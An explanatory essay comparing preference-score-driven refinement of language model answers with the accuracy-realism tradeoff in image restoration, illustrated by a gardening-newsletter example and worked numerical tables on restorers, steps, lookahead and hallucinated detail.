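# Preference Scores and Faithfulness in the Iterative Refinement of AI Outputs

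## How a finished answer is refined, and how an image is restored

Refinement-based alignment adjusts a language model's answers to fit human preferences without retraining the model. After the model writes an answer, a further step rewrites it until people, or a program trained to predict their choices, rate it higher. Rewriting needs only the text of the answer, so it also works on commercial models whose internals outsiders can't access. But it changes wording that somebody may be about to rely on.

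The secretary of a gardening club types some notes into a chatbot. Eight tomato beds got a new compost and yielded 44 kg. Eight beds without it yielded 40 kg. The composted beds get more sun. She asks for two sentences for the newsletter on what the trial found, and adds that they shouldn't oversell it, because the committee votes in March on whether to buy more. The chatbot's first answer, the draft, reads:

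> The beds with the new compost gave about a fifth more tomatoes than the beds without it. They also get more sun, so the compost may not be the reason.

The rewriting step turns this into:

> Our new compost raised the tomato harvest by 10%, from 40 kg to 44 kg! Compost also helps soil hold water, so you could try a layer on your own beds this spring.

Someone comparing the two could easily prefer the revision, because it is warmer, gives exact figures and ends with a tip. It also corrects a mistake, since 44 is a tenth more than 40, not a fifth. But it no longer mentions the sun or the doubt it raised, so it presents a difference between beds as an effect of compost. The sentence about water is true but comes from neither the notes nor the draft. The club's newsletter also now recommends compost, although the committee has not yet voted.

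### Draft, revision and score

The base model is the language model that writes the draft, and the refiner is the model that takes the prompt and the draft and writes a revised answer. The refiner can be a separate, much smaller network, like the one Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained in *Aligner* to "copy and correct" the answers of larger models, keeping what was good and changing the rest. The refiner can also be the base model itself, instructed to improve its own answer. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of methods that learn from rewards, groups these techniques together because they act after the model has produced its output and leave its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged. One of the survey's examples is Self-Refine, in which a single model writes the answer, the criticism and the new version.

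Someone or something then has to judge whether the new version is better. Human raters can do this, but slowly. A reward model is a network trained on human preferences, often records of which of two answers people chose. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. A judge model is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade an answer or choose between two. *DIFFPO* (Chen, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used both, with ArmoRM as the reward model and GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 graded answers from 1 to 10 on one benchmark and compared them in pairs on another. All these numbers are preference scores, which measure how much an answer is liked or how much a program predicts that people would like it.

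Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, give the clearest account of how the pieces form a loop. The base model answers the same prompt several times, and a reward model, which they call a "proxy for human preferences", scores each answer. The program picks the highest- and lowest-scoring answers and asks the base model to explain why one beat the other. The base model uses this explanation to write suggestions, then uses the suggestions to write new answers, which the reward model scores. The program adds the new answers to a pool with the old ones and repeats the process. After a set number of rounds, it returns the highest-scoring answer in the pool.

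In one real example from the paper, the question is which universities are best for studying robotics. An answer that named only MIT scored −6.5, and a list of five universities scored −0.3. The model's critique attributed the higher score to the list being more comprehensive, and its suggestions were to add still more, such as job placement rates and industry partnerships. The user had supplied no job placement rates, so any in the next version had to come from the model's memory.

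Because the pool keeps every earlier answer, the best score in it can't fall from one round to the next. The claims can still change, however, because no step in the loop checks the winning answer's claims against those in the first answers, and the reward model scores a revision without access to the draft.

Caution is an obvious and often fair target for a refiner. Models with heavy safety training tend to hedge or decline when a plain answer would do no harm, and Ji and colleagues list making "overly conservative answers" more helpful among Aligner's main uses. The remark about the sun is the most useful part of the draft, but it looks a lot like one of these hedges.

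### A damaged image and its possible originals

Image restoration means estimating an original image, such as a sharp photograph, using only a version damaged by blur, noise or shrinking. Researchers usually create the damage themselves. For example, they shrink a clean picture, run a restoration method on the small version, and compare the result with the clean picture, called the ground truth. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) addresses the case relevant here, where the damage has destroyed information and no method can recover the original without error.

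Different images can become identical when blurred. For example, a simple blur that replaces each neighbouring pair of pixels with its average turns a row with brightness values 10, 30, 10, 30 into 20, 20, 20. It does the same to 30, 10, 30, 10 and to a plain grey row of four 20s. Three averages can't determine four pixel values, so no restorer can tell from the blurred row alone which row it came from. *Multiscale Super Resolution without Image Priors* (2026) makes the same point with a pair of signals that differ before a blur two pixels wide and are identical after it.

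Real tasks require the restorer to fill in far more. Saharia, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Image Super-Resolution via Iterative Refinement*, enlarged faces from 16 × 16 pixels to 128 × 128, so the restorer had to produce 64 pixels for every one it received. The program in *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) searches for realistic faces that shrink back to the given small image, and it found sets of visibly different faces that all shrink to the same small image. Without the ground truth, any of them could have been the person in the picture. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the enlargement.

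So a restored image can be good in two senses. Distortion is the average difference between restored images and their originals, and one needs the originals to measure it; researchers call such measures full-reference. Perceptual quality is how closely the restorer's outputs, taken as a population, match the population of real images. The particular original plays no part in it, and no-reference measures estimate it from the output alone. Blau and Michaeli separate the two with an extreme case. A program that ignored its input and handed back real photographs at random would have perfect perceptual quality, and its distortion would be very large. (They went on to prove that the two aims conflict for any restorer once the damage has lost information.)

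Like a no-reference measure, a preference score for a revised answer is computed without the draft. The resemblance is loose, since a reward model or judge does see the prompt. In the compost case, the prompt contains the secretary's notes, so a careful judge could notice that the revised answer omits the sun.

### Why the comparison suggests itself

Saharia and colleagues built SR3, an image restorer that works by repeated refinement. It starts with pure random noise and removes a little at each step, using the damaged photograph as a guide, until a sharp image remains. *Perceptually Regularized Diffusion Model for Image Super-Resolution* (2026) builds on SR3, and describes the damaged input as fixing the overall structure and the noisy image as carrying the fine detail that the steps make realistic.

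Chen and colleagues applied this idea to text. Their method, DiffPO, treats alignment as denoising whole answers, turning an unaligned answer into an aligned one "step by step" without changing the base model. Its formula closely resembles SR3's. As formulated, each DiffPO step produces the next version of the answer from the current version and the prompt, much as each SR3 step produces the next image from the current one and the damaged photograph. The researchers present this as an analogy and say that a rigorous theory of why the method works is still to come.

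Taken literally, the analogy treats the prompt as the damaged photograph and the draft as the noise. SR3's starting noise contains nothing about the picture, so removing it loses nothing, but a draft contains claims. "About a fifth" was a flaw that deserved removal and the sun was not, yet "denoising" describes both deletions equally well. Chen and colleagues describe the changes they want as changes of style and format. The step from "may not be the reason" to "raised the harvest" is partly a change of style, from tentative to upbeat, but it also added a new claim.

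Both fields also use the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. All the answers a model might give to one prompt, each with its probability, form such a distribution. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and despite its nickname of "KL distance", it isn't a true distance. If the base model mentions the sun in nine answers out of ten, and after refinement only five in ten mention it, then for that feature alone the divergence of the refined answers from the base model's is 0.51. In the other direction it is 0.37. Developers who train a model on preference scores commonly subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the model from moving too far from its starting version. In restoration, the KL divergence is one of the measures that Blau and Michaeli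 allow for perceptual quality.

The divergence compares populations, though, and reveals little about single answers. A refiner could throw every draft away and have the base model answer the prompt again. Its outputs would have exactly the base model's distribution, so the divergence would be zero, yet a reader who compared a revision with its draft might find half the claims replaced. The restorer that returns random photographs has a more severe form of the same problem.

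### Faithful to what?

Unlike a restored photograph, a refined answer has no ground truth, because the base model's output is not a damaged copy of an earlier, perfect answer. Calling a revision faithful therefore means little without specifying what it is faithful to.

The draft is the nearest candidate for what a revision should be faithful to. Fidelity to the draft is the extent to which the revision keeps the draft's claims, degree of certainty and emphasis. This follows common usage in research on text generation, where *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines faithfulness as consistency with the source that the model received. The survey distinguishes this from factuality, which it measures against knowledge of the world. The two can conflict. In an example from *FaithBench* (2024), a set of test cases for summaries, a summary that calls water odourless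 is correct but unfaithful if the source passage states that water has a smell.

Factual accuracy is how far the claims in a text are true, whatever the draft said. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from correctness with two tests of an answer against a reference. An answer fails the faithfulness test if the reference doesn't support every claim in it. It fails the correctness test only if some claim contradicts the reference or some specific claim is false. An answer that adds a true detail, such as the line about compost and water, therefore fails the first test but passes the second. Applying these tests to refinement requires care, because their reference is an answer that somebody vouches for, while a draft can be wrong. For example, "10%" is right even though it contradicts the draft's "about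 a fifth".

A silent correction is not always welcome, either. Some tasks require an account of what a source says, whether or not it is true. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) give the examples of a summarizer that should report a controversial claim as written and a clinical tool that should record a patient's symptoms as the patient described them. They count silent correction in such tasks as a failure, but accept a faithful report with a separate, open disclaimer. If the secretary had written the draft herself and asked for a check of the commas, changing her figure without telling her would have been the same kind of failure.

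What the person wanted settles such cases. Fidelity to intent is how far the revision says what the user or writer wanted said, and it has the least settled place in the literature. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) comes close to this idea when it lists conflict with the user's instructions as a faithfulness error, but it puts conflict with the model's own earlier text in the same category, which merges intent and draft. Instructions also don't cover everything a person wants. The secretary said not to oversell but didn't rule out gardening advice, though anyone who knew about the vote would have guessed that she didn't want it.

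The table sorts the compost revision by these three standards.

| Change in the revision | Fidelity to the draft | Factual accuracy | Fidelity to intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "About a fifth" becomes 10% | Worse | Better | Better |
| The extra sun disappears | Worse | No false statement results from the cut alone | Worse |
| "May not be the reason" becomes "raised" | Worse | Worse: the trial can't show a cause | Worse |
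| Compost helps soil hold water | Worse: an addition | True | Off the point |
| Advice to try a layer | Worse: an addition | Not a factual claim | Worse |

All five rows show drift, which is any change in content between draft and revision, good or bad. A tool that measured only distance from the draft would flag both the repaired figure and the lost doubt. A fact-checker that went through the revision sentence by sentence would miss the omission of the sun, because the revision has no sentence about it.

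An invented example can't show whether methods of this kind raise judged quality while losing content, because its author chose the losses. It is also unclear whether they must lose content. An image restorer invents detail because its input has lost some, whereas a refiner has the whole draft and could in principle keep every claim, though it may still lack the facts or a clear statement of what the user wanted. If content does go missing while scores rise, detecting the loss requires a measurement other than the preference score.

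## Why accurate restorations look unreal and realistic ones are less accurate

Suppose a restorer must recover four pixel values from the blurred row 20, 20, 20, and the original was either 10, 30, 10, 30 or 30, 10, 30, 10, with equal probability. If the restorer picks one of these, it is exactly right half the time and off by 20 at every pixel the other half, so its squared error averages 200 per pixel. If it returns four 20s instead, it is always off by 10 at every pixel, for a squared error of 100. This halves the error, but the result is a uniform grey row, while both possible originals alternate between darker and lighter pixels.

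The four 20s are the posterior mean, the average of all originals that could explain the damaged input, weighted by probability. No other answer has a lower average squared error. In a photograph, the same averaging blurs away hair and grass because each possible original puts the strands in slightly different places. Posterior sampling instead draws one possible original at random, in proportion to its probability given the input. The resulting pictures are sharp but, on average, further from the true original.

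For years researchers blamed the conflict between accuracy and realism on poor measures of error and looked for better ones. Blau and Michaeli proved that a better measure can't remove the conflict.

### Realism as a real-or-fake test

X is the original image, Y is the damaged version and X̂ is the restored image. Distortion is the average of Δ(X, X̂), where Δ can be any measure that is never negative and is zero for identical images. Perceptual quality is d(p_X, p_X̂), a divergence between the distributions of real and restored images. Lower values are better for both.

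This second definition follows from a simple experiment. An observer sees either a real image or a restored one, each with probability ½, and has to say which it is. The best possible observer succeeds with probability ½ + ½ d_TV, where d_TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the distributions of real and restored images give to any one set of images. This observer can only guess if the distributions are identical, and is always right if they never overlap, as with grey rows and striped rows. Human observers do worse, and which divergence best matches human perception is still an open question, but the main results hold for nearly all divergences.

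They rest on two assumptions. The first is that the damage loses information. Otherwise, the posterior mean, a posterior sample and the original would all be the same image, and there would be no tradeoff between accuracy and realism. The second is that all the restorer's information about this particular original comes from the input Y, though it may also use randomness and anything learned from other images. A second photograph of the same scene would count as part of Y.

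Squared error produces the grey row because it rewards averaging, but restorations can be unrealistic even under a measure that doesn't. Blau and Michaeli tested one that counts every wrong answer as equally wrong, so the best strategy is to return the single most probable original. They added noise to handwritten digits from a collection in which one image in eleven was blank, while each particular digit image had a 1 in 59,400 chance of being drawn. As the noise grew, the most probable original was more and more often the blank one. Each output was a valid member of the collection, but too many were blank for the outputs as a group to resemble it.

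They then proved a general version. If information is lost and exactly one restorer has the lowest error under some distortion measure, its outputs may match the distribution of real images, but an arbitrarily small change in the statistics of the problem can destroy the match. If several restorers tie for the lowest error, at least one of them fails to match. A match does occur when the original is −1 or +1 with equal probability and the noise is Gaussian. Guessing the sign of the input is then right as often as possible, and the guesses have exactly the right distribution. But nobody can rely on such a coincidence for photographs, especially when using one measure for several tasks and noise levels.

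### The curve between accuracy and realism

How realistic can a restorer be if its error must stay below some limit D? Blau and Michaeli define the answer as a function:

P(D) = the minimum of d(p_X, p_X̂) over all restorers with E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

Here E stands for the average over originals, damage and any randomness in the restorer. The function never increases as the limit D rises, because the minimum is then taken over every restorer that already met the limit plus any new ones.

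The function is also convex, which means that its graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. Suppose one restorer is the most realistic with error at most D₁, and another is the most realistic with error at most D₂. For each image, a third restorer uses the first with probability λ and the second otherwise. Its average error is at most λD₁ + (1 − λ)D₂, and its outputs are a mixture of theirs. If the divergence is convex in its second argument, as the KL divergence and total variation are, the mixture is no further from real images than the weighted average of the two distances. So the third restorer is on or below the straight line, and the most realistic restorer within that error bound is at least as good.

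The proof doesn't use any property of Δ, so the curve has this shape whether one measures error pixel by pixel or by comparing features inside a neural network. Its height and steepness differ between measures.

Accuracy and realism conflict because, as shown earlier, the most accurate restorer generally fails to match real images, which puts the left end of the curve above zero. Without that result, a curve that never increases could be flat at zero, with no conflict. Because the curve is also convex, a restorer that is already very accurate has to give up a lot of realism for a little more accuracy, and one that is already very realistic has to accept a lot of extra error for a little more realism.

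### What perfect realism costs

A single-number example shows how much accuracy a realistic restoration loses. Suppose the original value X, such as one pixel's brightness relative to the average, comes from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The damage adds noise from another standard normal distribution, so the damaged value is Y = X + noise, with as much noise as signal.

On average, half of any observed value is noise, so the posterior mean is Y/2. Its mean squared error is 0.5, the lowest possible. But its outputs have a variance of 0.5, compared with 1 for the originals, so the restored values cluster closer to zero, much as a denoised photograph loses contrast. An ideal observer shown one number at a time would answer "restored" whenever the number was within 0.83 of zero, and would be right 58% of the time.

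Posterior sampling puts the missing variation back by having the restorer draw one of the possible originals at random. Given Y, these follow a normal distribution centred on Y/2 with variance 0.5. The outputs then have variance 1, the observer's accuracy falls to 50%, and the error is 1.0, twice the minimum.

For squared error, posterior sampling always has twice the minimum error. Given the input, the original and the sample are independent draws from the same distribution. The average squared distance from each to the posterior mean is the minimum error. Because their deviations from that mean are independent and average to zero, the average squared distance between the draws is the sum of the two, or twice the minimum. Posterior sampling is perfectly realistic, so perfect realism never requires more than doubling the minimum squared error. Researchers usually report squared error as PSNR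 (peak signal-to-noise ratio), a logarithmic scale in decibels on which higher is better. Doubling the error lowers PSNR by 3 dB.

That is only an upper bound, and in this example realism requires a much smaller increase in error. Multiplying Y by 1/√2 instead of 1/2 also gives outputs with variance 1, so this restorer is perfectly realistic too. Its error is 2 − √2, or about 0.586, which is 17% above the minimum. Posterior sampling does worse because it restores the variation by adding random noise unrelated to the original, while the 1/√2 restorer only rescales the input.

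| Restorer | Output when Y = 2 | Mean squared error | Variance of outputs (originals: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return Y unchanged | 2 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Posterior mean, Y/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Halfway between Y/2 and Y/√2 | 1.21 | 0.521 | 0.73 |
| Best perfectly realistic restorer, Y/√2 | 1.41 | 0.586 | 1 |
| Posterior sampling | Random, centred on 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Random draw that ignores Y | Random, centred on 0 | 2.0 | 1 |

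The outputs of posterior sampling look right as a group, but their average squared error from the originals here is the same as that of the noisy inputs.

For squared error, Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found the exact curve. They measured realism by the Wasserstein-2 distance. To compute it, one pairs the members of one distribution with those of the other so that the average squared distance between partners is as small as possible, and then takes the square root. For two bell curves with the same mean, it is simply the difference between their standard deviations. With D* for the error of the posterior mean and P* for its distance from real images, the lowest error possible at distance P is

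D(P) = D* + (max{P* − P, 0})²

The formula depends on the images and the damage only through D* and P*. In the example, D* is 0.5 and P* is 1 − 1/√2, about 0.293. Setting P to zero gives 0.5 + 0.293², which is the 0.586 found above.

The formula depends on the assumption that the restorer uses only the input to produce its output. Under that assumption, any restorer's squared error is D* plus the average squared distance between its output and the posterior mean. No restorer can reduce D*, so minimizing the error means shifting the posterior mean's outputs as little as possible to bring them within P of real images. They start at distance P*, so the shift is P* − P, and the extra error is the square of that shift.

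Freirich and colleagues also showed how to build a restorer for each point on the curve. Let X* be the posterior mean and X̂₀ the most accurate of the perfectly realistic restorers. Then

X̂_P = (1 − P/P*) X̂₀ + (P/P*) X*

is optimal at distance P. Anyone who has one accurate network and one realistic network can approximate the points between them by averaging their outputs pixel by pixel, with no further training. In the example, the halfway point multiplies Y by 0.604 and has an error of 0.521. So closing the first half of the gap in realism adds 0.021 to the error, and closing the second half adds another 0.064.

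Freirich and colleagues found that perfect realism raises the minimum error by the full factor of two when the damage leaves some parts of an image perfectly recoverable and the rest completely unrecoverable. In the striped row, for example, the input fixes the average brightness exactly but contains nothing about the order of the stripes, so realism unavoidably raises the error from 100 to 200. The researchers think most practical problems are unlike this, which would mean that posterior sampling usually gives up more accuracy than it needs to. In the one-number example, the extra error increases with the noise: perfect realism raises the error 2% above the minimum when the noise variance is 0.1, 17% when it is 1, and 52% when it is 9.

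### Sixteen algorithms and an empty corner

These statements describe ideal restorers. To see how real ones compare, Blau and Michaeli tested 16 super-resolution algorithms, which enlarge a small picture into a sharp one. Each algorithm enlarged the photographs in the BSD100 test set fourfold. They measured realism with NIQE, a no-reference measure of how far an image departs from the statistics of natural pictures. They measured distortion with six full-reference measures, ranging from pixel error to a comparison of neural-network features, and made a separate plot for each.

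In all six plots, no algorithm combined low error with high realism. Near this empty region, algorithms with less error were less realistic, as measured by NIQE. Further away, some of the full-reference measures correlated well with realism, because a mediocre algorithm can improve in both respects at once. This helps explain how the field came to treat accuracy as a stand-in for visual quality. According to Blau and Michaeli, algorithms up to 2016 occupied only the accurate but less realistic part of the plane. Human raters had judged later methods such as SRGAN superb, and the no-reference scores matched those ratings, while the scores from all the full-reference measures conflicted with them.

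The empty corner doesn't prove a limit, since a better algorithm than these 16 might fill it. The pattern persisted when Blau and Michaeli replaced NIQE with three other no-reference measures, and when they used colour images instead of brightness alone. It was weaker for distortion measures that capture similarity of content. The most realistic algorithms had a root-mean-square error nearly √2 times that of the most accurate ones, so they lost almost the full 3 dB, though a better algorithm might have lost less.

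They recommended that researchers always report one measure of accuracy and one of realism. One algorithm then counts as better than another only if it scores better on both. If each scores better on one, the choice depends on the use. A radiologist needs accuracy, while someone enlarging a holiday picture may prefer realism.

Another experiment used a range of networks trained to remove noise from handwritten digits, each with a different weight on realism. Training minimized squared error plus a weighted realism term, which came from a second network that learned to tell restored digits from real ones. As the weight rose, the outputs went from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate, along a curve close to the theoretical limit. One of these networks matched the error of the most-probable-original strategy, and its outputs were far more realistic. The drawback is that every point on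 the curve needs its own trained network.

### Choosing a point by the number of steps

A restorer that works in small steps can reach many points on the tradeoff between accuracy and realism with one network. *Inversion by Direct Iteration* (Delbracio and Milanfar, 2023) trains a network to estimate the original from a blend of t parts damaged image and 1 − t parts clean image, for every t between 0 and 1. Restoration starts from the damaged image, at t = 1. With N steps, the first step moves the image 1/N of the way towards the network's estimate. The network then makes a new estimate from the slightly cleaner image, and the process repeats until the last step moves the image all the way to the current estimate.

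With a single step, the output is the network's first estimate, which is ideally the posterior mean. With more steps, each new estimate starts from an image that is already closer to some of the possible originals than to others, so it averages over fewer of them.

In the one-number example, the ideal estimate from a value x is x/(1 + t²) when the remaining noise is t times the original noise. Suppose Y = 2 and the restorer takes two steps. At t = 1 the ideal estimate from 2 is 1, and the first step moves halfway there, to 1.5. At t = 0.5 the ideal estimate from 1.5 is 1.2, and the second step ends there. A single step would have ended at 1.

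| Steps | Output | Mean squared error | Variance of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 Y | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 Y | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.652 Y | 0.546 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.685 Y | 0.568 | 0.94 |
| Limit | Y/√2 | 0.586 | 1 |

Each row lies exactly on Freirich and colleagues' curve, and the process ends at the perfectly realistic restorer with the least error. Photographs come with no such guarantee, but accuracy still falls as realism rises. Delbracio and Milanfar tested the method on motion blur, defocus, JPEG compression and super-resolution. In motion deblurring, their model had its best PSNR after one step, and more steps greatly improved the perceptual measures. With ten steps, its PSNR was 31.49 dB and its FID was 3.55. FID compares the features that a neural network extracts from a set of restored images with those of real ones, and lower is better. Restormer, which predicts the sharp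 image in one pass, had a higher PSNR of 32.92 dB but a much worse FID of 19.33.

Taking more steps is sometimes not enough to make a restoration sharp. In super-resolution, the pictures stayed blurry until Delbracio and Milanfar added a little random noise to the input. The striped row suggests why. Four 20s are exactly halfway between the two candidates, so by symmetry every new estimate is grey again, however many steps the restorer takes. A little noise breaks the tie, and later steps enlarge it into one pattern or the other, so chance decides which pattern appears.

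Stopping early is another control. Cohen, Achituve and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Image Restoration via Latent Consistency Flow Matching*, restored badly damaged faces by first estimating the posterior mean, then adding noise, then moving the result towards realistic faces in a few steps. They worked on a compressed representation of the image and measured the picture after each stage:

| Stage | PSNR (higher is more accurate) | FID (lower is more realistic) |
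|---|---|---|
| Damaged input | 25.26 | 145.29 |
| Estimated posterior mean | 26.43 | 72.57 |
| After adding noise | 26.20 | 78.91 |
| Step 1 | 26.25 | 63.19 |
| Step 2 | 25.85 | 55.66 |
| Step 3 | 25.63 | 46.36 |
| Step 4 | 25.56 | 40.21 |
| Final output | 25.55 | 39.75 |

Accuracy peaks at the posterior mean. From there to the final output, PSNR falls by 0.88 dB, well short of 3 dB, while FID nearly halves. The finished face looks dramatically better to a viewer than the damaged input, but its PSNR is only 0.29 dB higher, much as posterior sampling was no more accurate than the noisy number itself.

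Adding steps improves realism only up to a point. Delbracio and Milanfar saw results get worse in some tasks after a certain number of steps, probably because small errors accumulate. *Prior-Informed Flow Matching for Graph Reconstruction* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the reconstruction of incomplete graphs. The distance from real graphs dropped sharply over the first few steps, then levelled off or rose again at some noise levels. The noise settings that gave the most realistic graphs differed from the one that gave the most accurate reconstructions.

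### A control inside the model

In *Flow Map Denoisers*, Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2026) found a way to adjust the balance between accuracy and realism without changing the number of steps. Their network is one of a family of models that gradually turn noise into an image. At any point along the way, it can predict the average direction of travel over the stretch ahead, and the user chooses the length of that stretch, which they call the lookahead. With no lookahead, the prediction points to the average of the possible clean images, known as the posterior mean, and with full lookahead it points to the realistic image at the end of the path.

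When the original data follow a bell curve with the same variance in every direction, changing the lookahead provably traces the optimal curve exactly. In the one-number example, the two extremes are Y/2 and Y/√2. For photographs, the network runs inside a solver that alternates between fitting the damaged input and removing noise. On pictures of animal faces with 90% of the pixels missing, going from no lookahead to full lookahead lowered PSNR from 24.99 to 23.23 dB and improved FID from 13.49 to 9.11. On similar pictures with motion blur, PSNR fell from 25.40 to 23.31 dB and FID improved from 20.37 to 14.04.

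The amount of error added for each gain in realism is far from constant. In a test on Gaussian blur, a lookahead of 0.4 raised the root-mean-square error from 15.94 to 17.61 and improved FID, a measure of realism, from 37.83 to 24.63. Full lookahead raised the error further, to 18.03, but improved FID only to 24.48. This matches the prediction from convexity that the last gains in realism add the most error for their size. When the damage removed one large square from the picture, however, the relation between lookahead and this tradeoff broke down near full lookahead.

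Zilberstein and colleagues also tried the averaging recipe inside the same solver. At almost the same error, averaging the two extremes scored 0.0068 on KID, a metric related to FID where lower is better, while the lookahead scored 0.0036 in half the computing time. This is consistent with Freirich and colleagues' result, because their recipe is optimal only if the realistic extreme is the most accurate of all perfectly realistic restorers, and nobody can guarantee that for a network trained on photographs.

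The amount of random noise can also control the balance between accuracy and realism, though less dependably. Wang and colleagues had earlier proposed scaling the noise that a diffusion model adds while it restores an image. When Zilberstein and colleagues rebuilt that method for Gaussian blur, raising the noise from half to full strength increased the error from 21.84 to 23.24 and improved FID from 49.57 to 27.52. With no noise, both measures were worse than at half strength. Changing the noise didn't work as a control in their own solver. When they filled in missing pixels, raising the noise by half pushed the error to 67, because the network then received images noisier than those it had learned to clean.

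### When both get worse

*Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal in Zero-shot Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pursues accuracy first and realism second. Its method searches for the most probable original, which is a good substitute for the posterior mean when the plausible originals are similar. It then adds noise to this estimate and runs posterior sampling from there. The user sets the balance between accuracy and realism by choosing how much noise to add, from none, which keeps the accurate estimate, to the maximum, which makes the method ordinary posterior sampling.

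They tested a version that works on compressed images with 100 photographs and six kinds of damage. The settings 0 and 600 stand for no added noise and a large amount:

| Task | PSNR at 0 | PSNR at 600 | FID at 0 | FID at 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold enlargement | 25.03 | 24.49 | 107.57 | 87.20 |
| Deblurring | 26.42 | 25.59 | 90.80 | 85.01 |
| Half the pixels missing | 28.14 | 27.22 | 61.35 | 92.23 |
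| High dynamic range | 25.86 | 23.06 | 108.79 | 116.08 |
| Compressed sensing | 22.87 | 22.90 | 113.06 | 113.58 |
| Nonlinear deblurring | 24.27 | 24.29 | 119.43 | 118.69 |

The extra stage made pictures more realistic but less accurate, as expected, only in enlargement and ordinary deblurring. With half the pixels missing, and in high dynamic range reconstruction, it made them both less accurate and less realistic. In the last two tasks it changed almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to the low noise in this test. When the input leaves few plausible originals, the accurate answer is already close to a realistic one, so there is little realism to gain. They also acknowledge that their sampler is an approximation, and its errors can reduce accuracy without adding realism.

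The same control can also improve both accuracy and realism. When Zilberstein and colleagues used the version that works directly on pixels to restore images of animal faces with missing pixels, raising the setting from 0 to 100 lowered the error from 21.44 to 18.77 and improved FID from 55.52 to 27.33. The theorem is consistent with all these outcomes because it limits only the best possible restorer at each level of error. A restorer that falls short of that limit can still get better or worse on both measures at once.

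Newer methods still find such room. *Residual Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) plotted several points for fourfold enlargement by varying a model's fast-sampling settings. One variant beat a rival method on both axes, even though the rival had trained directly on one of them, a measure called LPIPS. But LPIPS uses features from a neural network to compare a restored image with its original. That makes it a measure of distortion by Blau and Michaeli's definitions, and Cohen and colleagues list it as one. Many papers nevertheless use it for the realism axis, so they partly plot one kind of accuracy against another.

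## Invented detail in restored images and how it is detected

A restoration program that enlarges a photograph of a shop may leave the shop's sign blurred, or it may put a sharp but wrong word on the sign. The two pictures can have the same squared error, but only the wrong word misleads viewers. Researchers call such a word hallucinated detail, meaning realistic content that the input or the original doesn't support. They disagree about what counts, so they measure it differently.

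### Hallucination as uncertainty

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, treat hallucination as a form of uncertainty. When many originals could explain an input, a realistic restorer has to commit to details that the input doesn't determine. They measure uncertainty by entropy power:

N(X) = (1/2πe) e^(2h(X)/d)

Here h is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and d is the number of values in the image. For a single normally distributed number, entropy power is the variance. The inherent uncertainty of a restoration problem is N(X|Y), the entropy power of the original given the damaged input. It is 0.5 in the one-number example, where signal and noise both have variance 1.

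A restorer's own uncertainty is the entropy power of its error given the input. The function U(P) is the lowest value this can take at a given level of realism:

U(P) = the minimum of N(X̂ − X | Y) over all restorers with D(X, X̂ | Y) ≤ P

For each input, the divergence D compares the restorer's outputs with the originals that could have produced that input, and then averages over inputs. This is stricter than Blau and Michaeli's definition, which compares all restored images with all real ones. The observer in the real-or-fake test would now see the damaged picture next to the clean one.

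Cohen and colleagues prove that U(P) never increases as the limit P rises. For one measure of realism, the Rényi divergence of order ½, they also give explicit bounds:

η(P) · N(X|Y) ≤ U(P) ≤ η(P) · N(X_G|Y)

η(P) = 2e^(2P/d) − √((2e^(2P/d) − 1)² − 1)

X_G is a Gaussian (bell-curve) variable with the same covariance as X. The factor η equals 2 at perfect realism and falls towards 1 as P grows, so perfect realism at least doubles the inherent uncertainty. The argument resembles the earlier one about the squared error of posterior sampling, but it uses the fact that the entropy power of the difference between two independent draws is at least the sum of their entropy powers.

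Between the two extremes, the lower bound is wrong. Its proof replaces the actual distributions with Gaussian ones, and a simple restorer violates the bound. Suppose an image has 100 values, the possible originals for each input follow a Gaussian distribution, and the restorer returns either the posterior mean or a posterior sample with equal probability. Its divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69, so the bound requires its uncertainty to be at least 1.79 times the inherent amount, but it is at most 1.43 times that amount. The doubling at perfect realism still holds.

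Cohen and colleagues also conclude that the tradeoff is more severe for larger images. At P = 0.1, η rises from 1.40 for a single value to 1.91 for 100 values. P limits the divergence of the whole image, so if it stays fixed as pixels are added, each pixel must be more realistic. If the limit grows in proportion to the number of pixels, η stays the same.

Their worked example uses the one-number problem and considers only restorers that add random noise to the posterior mean. Realism here is the symmetric KL divergence, the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. The published derivation puts standard deviations where this divergence has variances, which makes the uncertainty too low everywhere except at P = 0:

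| P | U(P), published formula | U(P), corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

Even with the correction, giving up a little realism removes over a third of the added uncertainty.

### A realistic restorer that adds no uncertainty

The doubling depends on judging realism separately for each input. The restorer Y/√2 is perfectly realistic by Blau and Michaeli's definition, yet its uncertainty is only 0.5, the inherent amount. It uses no randomness, so once Y is fixed, its error varies only because the original does.

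Under the stricter standard, the same restorer fails completely. When Y is 2, the possible originals spread around 1 with variance 0.5, but the restorer always returns 1.41. An ideal observer who saw both numbers would immediately recognize the second as the restorer's output. Someone looking at a single enlarged photograph can't easily apply that test, so the claim that realism doubles uncertainty applies to fewer cases than it seems to.

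Cohen and colleagues also consider measuring the spread of the error over all inputs together, and expect similar behaviour. By that measure, the uncertainty of Y/√2 is 0.586, the same as its squared error.

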